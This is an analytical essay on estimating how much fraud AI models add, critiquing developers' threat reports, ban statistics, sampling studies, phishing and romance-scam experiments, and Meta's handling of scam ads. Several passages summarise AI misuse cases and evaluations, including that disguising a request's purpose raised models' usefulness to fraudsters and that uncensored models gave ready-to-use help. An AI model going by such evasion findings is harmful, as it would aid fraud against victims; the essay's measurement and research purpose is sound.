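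Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives three conditions under which attackers would leave hosted models: open models become about as cost-effective, safeguards on hosted models become too strict, or the work doesn't need a leading model. The essay is about hacking, but the third condition probably already holds for much fraud, since translating a romantic message doesn't require the best model. If a developer tightened its safeguards and half the fraudsters using its models moved to open ones, the abuse it counted would fall by half even if victims lost as much as before.

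Many frauds also use several models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies to its paid workers, and a third model for profile pictures. Each developer saw a different part of the same fraud, so adding up their counts would triple-count it.

### Three scam checks for every scam

The best-known figure on fraud and AI models is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than others were using it for scams. The executive summary of OpenAI's threat report gives this estimate without explaining the method.

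About a week earlier, OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a company newsletter, had put "scam checks", in which people ask whether something is a scam, at around 15 million messages a month worldwide. It also reported that for every "scammer attempt" to misuse ChatGPT, three people were using it to protect themselves.

If both sides of the ratio count messages, 15 million checking messages a month imply at least 5 million scam-related messages, because the ratio is "up to" three and a smaller ratio would mean more. But the threat report compares *uses*, while the newsletter compares *people* with *attempts*. Suppose a typical check takes three messages, so the 15 million messages represent 5 million checks. At three checks per scam conversation, there would be about 1.7 million scam conversations a month. If each contained 30 messages, fraudsters would be sending 50 million messages a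 month, ten times the first estimate.

OpenAI hasn't published what counts as a scam use, which months the estimate covers, how it found the cases, or an uncertainty interval. The most important missing figures are probably the shares of scam checks and scam uses that its method detects. A person who pastes in a text and asks "Does this look like a scam?" is easier to find than a fraudster who asks for a translation. If OpenAI's method caught 90% of the checks but only 30% of the scam uses, a true ratio of one to one would appear as three to one. Fraudsters who ask whether their own drafts look suspicious could also be miscounted as people checking for scams.

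The ratio of checks to scam uses can't be converted into losses either, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more loss than it is involved in. Suppose there are 3 million checks and 1 million scam uses, and one check in a hundred stops a payment of $500. The checks then save people $15 million. If one scam use in a thousand leads to a payment of $5,000, victims lose $5 million. If the payment is $50,000, they lose $50 million.

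The checks matter to an estimate of the model's overall effect on fraud, and it is reasonable for OpenAI to count them. But they belong in a separate calculation, in dollars, with evidence of how many people would have paid without the advice.

### Threat reports that mention victims or money

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports that mostly count cases of misuse they have stopped. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including hackers and propagandists as well as scammers. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two groups of accounts and no scams.

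OpenAI came closest to tracing losses in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. A scam against Indonesian men, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", began with social media ads for a fake dating service. When men responded, an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist sent them to Telegram, where "mentors" pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. The gang had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each victim's status and "kill" value, the amount the gang hoped to take in a final payment.

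OpenAI concludes from such inputs that the gang may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify either figure. Elsewhere in the same report, it describes the operation as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Neither a target nor a planned "kill" value is a record of a loss, because the fraud hasn't yet happened. Workers may also exaggerate their results to their supervisors.

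Such evidence can easily be wrong, as the only exact sum in the case shows. A victim received a letter with instructions to pay 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000. At about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, it is about $1,200, a tenth of OpenAI's figure.

These reports could still be useful to someone with access to payment records. If OpenAI gave the names to the Indonesian police, they could look for matching complaints and ask banks how much each person had paid. This would repeat Raval's comparison of customer lists with complaints, using a list from the gang's own AI account. The police could also calculate a conversion rate, because the list includes targets who never paid.

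A second case, "False Witness", involved fake lawyers who offered to recover money that people had lost to scams. OpenAI again found signs that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars but couldn't confirm the losses.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network, which OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. It calls the full losses "unknown". The scammers' messages suggested contact with hundreds of targets and mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* counted the targets as victims, reporting evidence of "hundreds" losing "thousands of dollars". At $3,000 each, three victims would have lost $9,000 in total, and 300 would have lost $900,000.

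Developers may also see what criminals demand. heise online's *Threat report* describes a 2025 case in which a criminal used Claude to steal data from 17 organisations and to help with ransom demands of up to $500,000. Ransom payments would have totalled $8.5 million (17 × $500,000) only if every organisation had received the maximum demand and paid it.

### Following an operation outside the model

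Influence operations are easier to follow than fraud because their posts are public. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate them on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic found little sign that real people had engaged with most of them.

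In its February report, OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts from one operation received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. Distribution probably matters as much in fraud. OpenAI considers the targeted ads a key reason that Date Bait attracted people. Applying a fixed conversion rate to every AI-written message would ignore differences in distribution.

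For hacking, some companies can see both the AI use and the damage. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that Google compares logs from its Gemini models with forensic evidence from real incidents. In another case, Anthropic watched a Russian espionage group use Claude to build tools for attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, and in July 2026 Microsoft published its own analysis of the same method. Neither example includes a financial loss.

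Case reports also can't show how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Ordinary scams that use AI for translation would rarely be included, although they may account for most of the money lost. An average of the cases in threat reports would therefore reflect what interests investigators as much as the fraud itself.

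### Millions of bans

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year. Editions of the page from February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 give 1.1 million, 690,000 and 1.45 million, respectively, for the three preceding half-years.

The eightfold rise in bans may not reflect an eightfold rise in misuse. The count isn't broken down by type, so the number of bans for fraud is unknown. It includes accounts that broke the commercial terms or connected from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. One organisation can also be behind thousands of bans. Anthropic found that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay requests, and that one pool of accounts serving the Chinese company Alibaba contained nearly 5,000. When a developer bans such accounts faster,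 resellers open more of them, which raises the total number of bans.

The figures on appeals don't measure the share of bans that were mistaken. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. People banned by mistake have more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of throwaway accounts, so the 10.6% is probably too high for bans as a whole. The 0.4% is probably too low, because some innocent users will not have appealed.

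### Anthropic's 832 hacking accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the actions in summaries of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. The most common family of techniques, developing tools such as malware, appeared in 69% of the accounts.

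The researchers chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because these had enough detail to identify the techniques, so they aren't a random sample. Someone who asks for one piece of code and leaves is less likely to be included than someone who works with Claude for weeks. The typical hacker on Claude may well use fewer techniques than the 16 used by the typical account in the study.

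Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations, but they note that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

A change in how the researchers selected accounts could produce the same shares. Suppose they had included 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones from the first half, and 100 riskier accounts and 80 low-risk ones from the second. The riskier share would rise from 33% to 56% even though the number of riskier accounts stayed the same. Their other evidence, that more accounts were asking for help inside networks they had already entered, is harder to explain this way, though it comes from the same selected group.

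The score is the sum of up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, up to 35 for what the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. A conventional risk formula multiplies the three, so an attack with no known victim scores zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that such an attack would still stand out, and they explain that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Addition is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but the resulting score doesn't measure damage. Estimating losses would require multiplication, because malware that nobody deployed has caused no losses.

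### How common mental-health crises are in ChatGPT

Two prevalence estimates on topics other than fraud show what sampling AI output can achieve. The first accompanied OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes an update the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania.

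The two shares differ by a factor of seven because one counts users and the other counts messages. If the affected users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show such signs. If they sent five times as many, the figure would be about one in 35. For fraud, the share of messages could be larger than the share of users. A gang that makes up 0.01% of users but sends 50 times as many messages as the average user would account for about 0.5% of messages.

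At such low rates, the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on OpenAI's correction for false flags, but it does show that the company can estimate the frequency of something present in one message out of 10,000. A similar figure for scams would be more informative than the three-to-one ratio, because an analyst could multiply it by the total number of messages. It would be harder to produce, however, because a romance scammer's messages may read the same as sincere ones, whereas signs of mania are visible in the text.

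### Sampling Grok's images

The second estimate came from an outside nonprofit campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images on the social network X. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had publicly posted. CCDH classified the sample with the help of AI.

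The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's results, which classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. That scales up to a total of 3,002,712. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images, and the method is far less precise than the seven-digit total implies.

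Sampling error for that total is nevertheless small, with a 95% interval of about 2.97 million to 3.03 million. The interval for images of children is proportionally wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate is based on only 101 images. If the AI had wrongly put one image in a thousand in this category, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes, but a person could check all 101.

The New York Times made its own estimate with a different method.

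| | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000, drawn at random | 525,000, posted January 1–7 |
| Judge | AI-assisted classification | Two AI models, with people checking a selection |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of adults and children | Sexualised images of women |
| Estimate | 3.0 million in 11 days | At least 1.8 million in nine days |
| Per day | About 273,000 | At least 200,000 |

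The New York Times (2026) used one model to find images that contained women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. heise online's *Analyses* describes the 1.8 million figure as a conservative reading of the results. The two extra days and the men and children in the CCDH's count explain much of the gap between the totals, and the definition of "sexualised" may explain some of the rest.

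The estimated 3 million images can't be treated as a count of victims, because an image alone often doesn't show whether the person in it exists or agreed to it. Headlines nevertheless called the images "deepfakes", which normally means fake images of real people. The estimate also leaves out images that Grok made without posting them on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app was reportedly still undressing pictures of real people after X had restricted the feature.

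The CCDH could do this work without xAI's help because Grok had posted the images publicly, so the CCDH could sample them, and because a reviewer could identify the abuse from the image alone. Conversations with ChatGPT or Claude are private, so only the developer can draw the sample. To identify fraud, a reviewer would also need to know who was writing to whom, which often requires records from the messaging app as well.

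## Estimating how much fraud an AI model adds

Even if an AI developer could identify every fraudster among its users, it would know only which frauds involved its model. To calculate the added loss, it would also have to estimate how much the same people would have taken without the model, which logs don't record.

### How a model can increase losses

A model can help a fraudster contact more people, persuade a larger share of them to pay, or take more money from each victim. It can also bring in new fraudsters who couldn't have run the scam without it.

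For an existing gang, these effects multiply. Suppose a gang without AI contacts 10,000 people a year, of whom 0.5% pay an average of $8,000. It takes $400,000 from 50 victims. With AI, it contacts 12,500 people and 0.6% of them pay, so it has 75 victims. The number of victims rises by half (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5), although neither change is large. If the average loss also rises by 10%, the gang takes $660,000, or 1.65 times as much as before. A new fraudster would have taken nothing without AI, so everything they take is added loss.

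Any one model adds less to fraud losses when fraudsters have substitutes for it. If the model refuses to help, a fraudster may use another model or hire a translator and earn almost as much.

### How much scam material AI writes

The best evidence concerns email. Researchers from Columbia University and other institutions worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to analyze hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the company had caught. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports their estimate that AI wrote at least 51% of the spam but only about 14% of the business email compromise messages in April 2025.

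Nobody can be certain who wrote a given email, but people wrote almost all emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Any of those that a detector flags can be counted as false positives and used to estimate its specificity. To measure sensitivity, the researchers generated emails with AI. Suppose a detector flags 1% of the old emails and 80% of the AI-written test emails. If it flags 41.3% of current spam, the correction for a judge's mistakes gives a true share of (0.413 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01), or 51%.

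This assumes that people still write as they did in 2022. If they have picked up habits from chatbots, the detector may now wrongly flag 5% of human emails instead of 1%. That would lower the AI share of spam in this example only from 51% to 48%, but it would lower a share of 14% to about 9%. The sample also leaves out emails that got past Barracuda's filters. The AI share had risen steadily since ChatGPT's launch, so it is probably higher now than in April 2025.

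KnowBe4, another security company, gives a much higher figure. *SoK* (2025), a paper on AI-written phishing, cites the company's estimate that 82% of phishing emails use language models. A broader definition of AI use could explain much of the gap.

Other channels are harder to measure. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit, could not distinguish human from AI text or quantify AI's influence. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work.

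The AI share could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 100%, depending on the type of scam and on what counts as using AI. A broad definition raises the share but lowers the average effect, because it includes gangs that use AI only to correct their spelling. Wei Hao, the email study's lead author, told TechRepublic that attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*). An analyst who uses one definition for the share and another for the effect will get the added loss wrong.

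### Experiments with phishing and romance scams

Whether AI makes a scam more persuasive depends on what it replaces. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on links in personalized emails written by AI, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate for a control group of ordinary scam emails was 12%. AI thus multiplied clicks by 4.5 compared with ordinary scam emails but did not increase them compared with the experts' emails. In an earlier trial with 112 participants, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), AI did much worse than the best human method, with click rates of 30–44% against 69–79%.

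Three later experiments used larger samples or measured outcomes closer to a payment. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. Gressel's team simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, some of whom received one-sided investment advice.

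| Experiment | People | Without AI | With AI | Steps left before a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues, same email to everyone | 3,653 | 4.1% clicked | 3.7% clicked | Give details or reply, then pay |
| Czybik and colleagues, personal emails | 3,276 | 24.2% clicked | 10.4% clicked | Give details or reply, then pay |
| Gressel and colleagues, week of chatting | 22 | 18% installed a harmless app | 46% installed one | Deposit money |
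| Akbulut and colleagues, investment task | Part of the 10,101 | Fewer staked a small bonus after reading cards | More staked it after a chat | Risk one's own savings |

In the university trial, general emails, which were the same for every recipient, did about equally well whether a person or an AI had written them, though the human version was about a password and the AI version about a survey. Everyone who received an AI-personalised email had public information online. Czybik and colleagues also sent the general emails to 600 people with such information, and about 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The researchers conclude that it almost tripled the rate, but that figure comes from a comparison with staff who mostly had no public information online.

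A phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI. But each AI email cost about $0.03. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour for the researcher, a click cost almost $10 with the human emails and about 30 cents with the AI ones. With a fixed budget and enough targets, a fraudster would have got over 30 times as many clicks from the AI emails.

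The university's spam filter let all the test emails through, so the trial couldn't measure how much AI helps emails evade filters. The staff also knew that a phishing exercise was coming.

Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. About ten of the 22 volunteers agreed when the AI asked, and four agreed when the human asked. If one fewer had agreed for the AI and two more for the human, the ratio would have been 1.5 instead of 2.5. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. The AI partner ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, and today's models may also do better.

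The investment task comes closest to measuring a payment. After talking to Gemini or reading cards that favored one fund, people could keep a bonus of about a dollar or stake it on their chosen strategy. People who had talked to Gemini were more likely to stake it. In a similar health task, the chat did not significantly increase the number who gave up bonus money for a food supplement. Neither task had a human persuader, so the results show that a conversation with AI can affect spending, but not that AI does this better than a human scammer.

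Other tests don't measure whether anyone is deceived. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used AI judges to compare AI-written emails with real phishing emails. The AI-written emails scored higher, mainly because they drew on the target's social media posts.

None of these ratios can be used as an estimate of the effect on payments. An AI email might attract extra clicks from people who would never send money, and then payments would rise less than clicks. If AI also improves the conversation that follows, payments could rise more than clicks.

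### Tests of whether models will help

The UK AI Security Institute instead tested models by posing as a fraudster. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 20,088 tests on 14 models, covering romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write the scoring rules. An AI judge then scored each answer from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use it.

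The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases and produced something ready to use in 5.6%. Hiding the purpose of a request raised the average score by 0.86 points. The paper concludes that information from the models provided relatively little uplift unless someone made extensive efforts to get around their safeguards.

The tests don't establish that AI adds little to fraud, because they asked mostly for criminal know-how, which an established gang already has. It needs translations and replies, and a model will often provide these because the requests look innocent. The tests also had no comparison group working without AI, and relied instead on experts' judgment of what a web search would have found.

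### The added-loss formula

Let *s* be the share of successful scams in which the fraudster used AI. Let *R* be the number of scams these fraudsters completed, divided by the number they would have completed without AI. They would then have completed a share *s*/*R* anyway, so

added share = *s* − *s*/*R* = *s*(*R* − 1)/*R*.

Epidemiologists use the same expression to calculate the population attributable fraction.

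In Gallup's survey, 12% of victims said their scam had included AI or a deepfake, and the estimated total loss was $68 billion. If *R* is 1.5, the added share is 0.12 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 4%, which comes to about $2.7 billion. Counting all the AI-involved loss would give $8.2 billion, three times as much. The 1.5 is only an illustration, because no experiment has measured *R* for payments. The table shows results for other values of *R* and for a case where AI is involved in half of all scams.

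| *R* | Added loss if *s* is 12% | Added loss if *s* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.1 | $0.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 1.5 | $2.7 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2 | $4.1 billion | $17.0 billion |
| 4.5 | $6.3 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 10 | $7.3 billion | $30.6 billion |
| All AI-involved loss | $8.2 billion | $34.0 billion |

When *R* is low, small differences in it greatly change the estimate of added loss. Once *R* is above about 4, most of the involved loss is added loss, and measuring *s* becomes more useful.

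*R* has to include the number of attempts as well as the conversion rate. An analyst who used only the click rates from the university trial would divide 10.4% by 24.2%, get an *R* of 0.43, and conclude that AI reduces fraud. That would be true only if a fraudster with AI sent no more emails than one writing by hand.

*s* has to be a share of successful scams, not of messages. If AI wrote 51% of scam emails and each was 1.5 times as likely to succeed as a human-written one, AI would be involved in 61% of the successes.

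The $2.7 billion also depends on several assumptions:

- **AI-involved scams cost victims the same on average as other scams.** The 12% is a share of cases, but the calculation applies it to money. If AI-involved scams cost twice as much as the others, their share of the money would be 21% and the added loss $4.9 billion.
- **Every fraudster who used AI would have been active without it.** If new entrants took a tenth of the AI-involved money, all of their takings would be added loss, and the total would rise to $3.3 billion.
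- **The extra victims would otherwise have kept their money.** If half of them would have lost the same amount to someone else, the added loss would fall to $1.4 billion.
- **Victims know whether the fraudster used AI.** Once their possible mistakes are taken into account, true shares of 4% and 28% are both consistent with the survey's 12%.

The last assumption is the weakest. With *s* at 4% and *R* at 1.1, the added loss is about $250 million. With *s* at 28% and *R* at 3, it is $12.7 billion, about 50 times as much. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the $68 billion.

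The formula also leaves out fraud that AI prevents. In Heiding (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails in one dataset without a false alarm. An estimate of AI's net effect would have to subtract the losses such detection prevents.

### From all AI to one developer's model

For a single model, the comparison is with whatever the fraudster would use instead:

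added share = share of scams using the model × (1 − scams completed with the alternative / scams completed with the model).

Suppose fraudsters use one developer's model in 40% of AI-assisted scams, which is 4.8% of all scams, or $3.3 billion in involved loss. Suppose also that they complete 1.5 times as many scams with this model as they would without AI, and 1.45 times as many with the next-best model. If all of them would switch to the next-best model, this model adds 4.8% × (1 − 1.45/1.5) = 0.16% of all scams, or about $109 million. If a tenth of them would give up on AI instead, it adds about $207 million. A small share of fraudsters who wouldn't switch can therefore add about as much to the estimate as a small difference in quality between the models.

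There is good evidence that fraudsters have alternatives. Mai and colleagues tested two "uncensored" models, which anyone can download and which have had their safeguards removed. These gave ready-to-use help in 22.5% of tests, four times the overall rate. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, had the highest predicted score for usable help and is small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer. Czybik and colleagues also used models on their own computers to research each target and write the personal emails.

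However, fraudsters don't treat all models as equal. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers had forbidden Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, and 30 of the 34 insiders described using VPNs to reach ChatGPT. They probably wouldn't go to this trouble if every alternative suited them just as well. But the interviews don't show how much a gang would lose by switching.

A developer could measure how much fraud its model adds with help from a messaging app. After the developer bans a gang, the app could track how many people the gang's accounts contact each day and how many reply. If activity drops by 30% and returns to normal within a week, the ban had little lasting effect. Outages of the model could provide similar evidence without the gang knowing that anyone had detected it, although a gang might wait for a short outage to end.

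As with interchangeable ad networks, the effect of a rule for all AI developers needs a separate estimate. That effect would depend heavily on open models, because fraudsters could keep using them.

### Estimates from expert judgment

Where nobody has measured a factor, an analyst can ask experts to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this developed by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The procedure divides risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success, and the damage per success. Experts estimate each factor with and without AI, giving a range as well as a best guess. They discuss their disagreements and estimate again. A simulation then combines the estimates.

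*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind, and language models standing in for experts did so for the other eight. By these estimates, AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the cases.

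The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. That is a problem for fraud estimates, because AI may have its largest effect on the number of attempts. The language models often gave lower estimates of these quantities than the experts did. The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

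The method would need some changes for fraud, because SaferAI linked its estimates to models' scores on two hacking benchmarks, which are a poor guide to romance scams. A fraud version could use results from persuasion experiments instead. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that an analyst can update as evidence comes in. They use phishing as their case study.

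Such models are most useful when they make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures showed no effect, that would be grounds for a review. They also acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to test a model against.

Yearly fraud totals can rule out only very large effects. Suppose experts had predicted that in 2025 gangs responsible for half of all losses would adopt AI and triple the amount they stole. Total losses would have doubled, but losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre rose by 26%. The prediction could still be right only if other kinds of fraud had fallen sharply or far fewer victims had complained. These totals could not test a predicted rise of 10%, because a new complaint form alone once increased the FTC's online complaints by 28%.

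Comparing groups of victims would be a better test. Insiders said that workers used ChatGPT to write to people in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages. If translation accounts for much of the added loss, losses should have grown faster among speakers of languages that the gangs couldn't previously write well. Experts could predict the size of that difference before anyone examined the bank data. They could also predict the results of phishing trials before publication, and comparing those predictions with the results would show within months whose estimates deserve more weight.

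### Efficiency or scale

Many of the people closest to the evidence think AI has so far made known scams more efficient. OpenAI's Jack Stubbs said this of most of the activity his team sees, and Hao's account of spam is similar. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. Gangs also leave the final stage, when the victim pays, to senior staff. On this view, *R* is only a little above 1.

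Others think the figures miss the effects of scale. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) argues that attackers previously had to choose between cheap, ineffective mass emails and expensive, effective personal ones, and that AI could change this. The university trial, in which each click cost 30 cents, supports this argument. Losses can also be miscategorized. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) notes that the statistics count voice-clone fraud as business email compromise. In one 2024 case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake.

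The two views are compatible, because efficiency can increase losses. Whether it does depends on how gangs use the time they save. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel's team examined, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them. If AI let each of these workers handle twice as many conversations, the gang could contact twice as many people, and losses might almost double even if AI were no more persuasive than the workers. Or the gang could keep the same number of targets with half the workers, which would raise its profits without adding to losses.

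The interviews suggest that gangs are only beginning to expand in this way. Gangs routinely used AI to translate and draft replies, but fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described trials in which one worker used it to talk to several victims at once. Chainalysis found nine times as many daily transfers to scams that had bought AI tools as to those that had not, but large gangs may be more likely to buy them.

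A messaging app has better data on this question than an AI developer does. It could take the scam accounts it banned in 2022 and those it bans now, and compare how many people each gang contacted and how many replied. If gangs now contact far more people and the share who reply is about the same, scale accounts for most of the change. If contacts per gang have barely changed, the savings have probably gone into profits.

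## Making an estimate that outsiders can check

A messaging app or an AI developer could make many of these measurements alone, but the public would see only the results the company chose to publish. Those results would be weak evidence even if the arithmetic were right, because the company would also choose the definition, the sample and the timing.

Suppose scams make up 0.8% of the ads on a network over a year. Counting only ads that break the network's written policy might reduce that to 0.4%. Sampling only the ads still running, after automated systems have removed many of the worst, might reduce it to 0.2%. If the company takes its sample just after a crackdown, the result might be 0.1%. Each choice is defensible, but together they make the published figure an eighth of the true one.

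A company can also measure often and publish only the most favorable results. If the true share stays at 0.20% and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02 points, the lowest of ten measurements will be about 0.17% on average. The company could present that as a 15% fall when nothing had changed. Outsiders may have an incentive to overstate fraud, since a security firm sells more protection when the threat looks large.

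### The Ad Library searches in Japan

In 2024 Japanese regulators were finding obvious scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters used internal documents to describe the company's response in *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, published by Interaksyon (2026).

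Meta's staff noticed the regulators were using the library as a "simple test" of how well the company handled scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents call this managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, with the aim of making them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

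Meta later changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which left out scams it had already blocked. It also compiled keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because the company also removed them from its platforms. He wrote that fewer scam ads in the library "means there are fewer scam ads on the platform".

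He is right about the direction, but the two declines can differ greatly in size. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. If staff delete 480 of those, scams in the search results fall by 96%, but scams on the platform fall by only 4.8%. Meta also ran a wider crackdown in Japan at the time, so the real decline may have been substantial, but the regulators' searches could no longer measure it. A random sample of the ads that Japanese users saw would have been much harder to influence, because staff can't know in advance which ads it will contain.

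The choice of country can mislead in a similar way. In Meta's tests, advertiser verification in Taiwan and Singapore immediately cut scam ads there by as much as 29%. But Meta's systems then showed the ads blocked in Taiwan to users elsewhere more often, and the harm would move with them, according to one internal document. An estimate for Taiwan alone would count the losses that moved to other countries as prevented.

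### What outside checks have tested

Meta chose the accounting firm EY to audit its prevalence figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures according to its own criteria and that its internal controls were adequate. It gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on whether reviewers had labelled content correctly. The audited figures had no category for scams.

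Checking the calculation behind an estimate can miss large errors in the judgments it relies on. Meta (2022) reports that it computes each metric at least twice, with separate programs, and investigates any difference above 0.1%. Its figure for nudity on Facebook that quarter was 0.03% of views. If reviewers had recognised only 60% of the violations and made no other mistakes, the true figure would have been 0.05%, but the two programs would still have agreed on 0.03%.

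Meta's summary of the result, Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, accurately says that the calculation was "fairly stated", but a reader could easily conclude that EY had checked how much harmful content users saw. The timing was also a weakness. An update to Sarang (2020), *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, announced on October 20, 2021 that EY would assess the quarter then under way. There is no sign that Meta behaved differently that quarter, but the audit can't rule it out because the period was announced in advance.

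The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content, and to pay for an independent audit of their compliance. Scott and Jahangir (2026) built a searchable library of these assessments and audits for outsiders, which they describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

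The audits mainly test processes. *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by KPMG, which itself does audits, reviews 23 of them. Some auditors compared published moderation figures with the platforms' internal data and found mismatches. Others found that platforms hadn't documented or verified how they calculated their figures. But an auditor can't test a figure for scam prevalence if the platform doesn't publish one.

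Auditors can also decline to reach a conclusion on the matters most in doubt. In the first audit of Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta (2024), the auditor reached conclusions on 54 provisions but not on another 14, because the European Commission was investigating them. A year later the auditor gave no overall opinion on either service for the same reason. X's auditor, in a similar position, gave a negative overall opinion.

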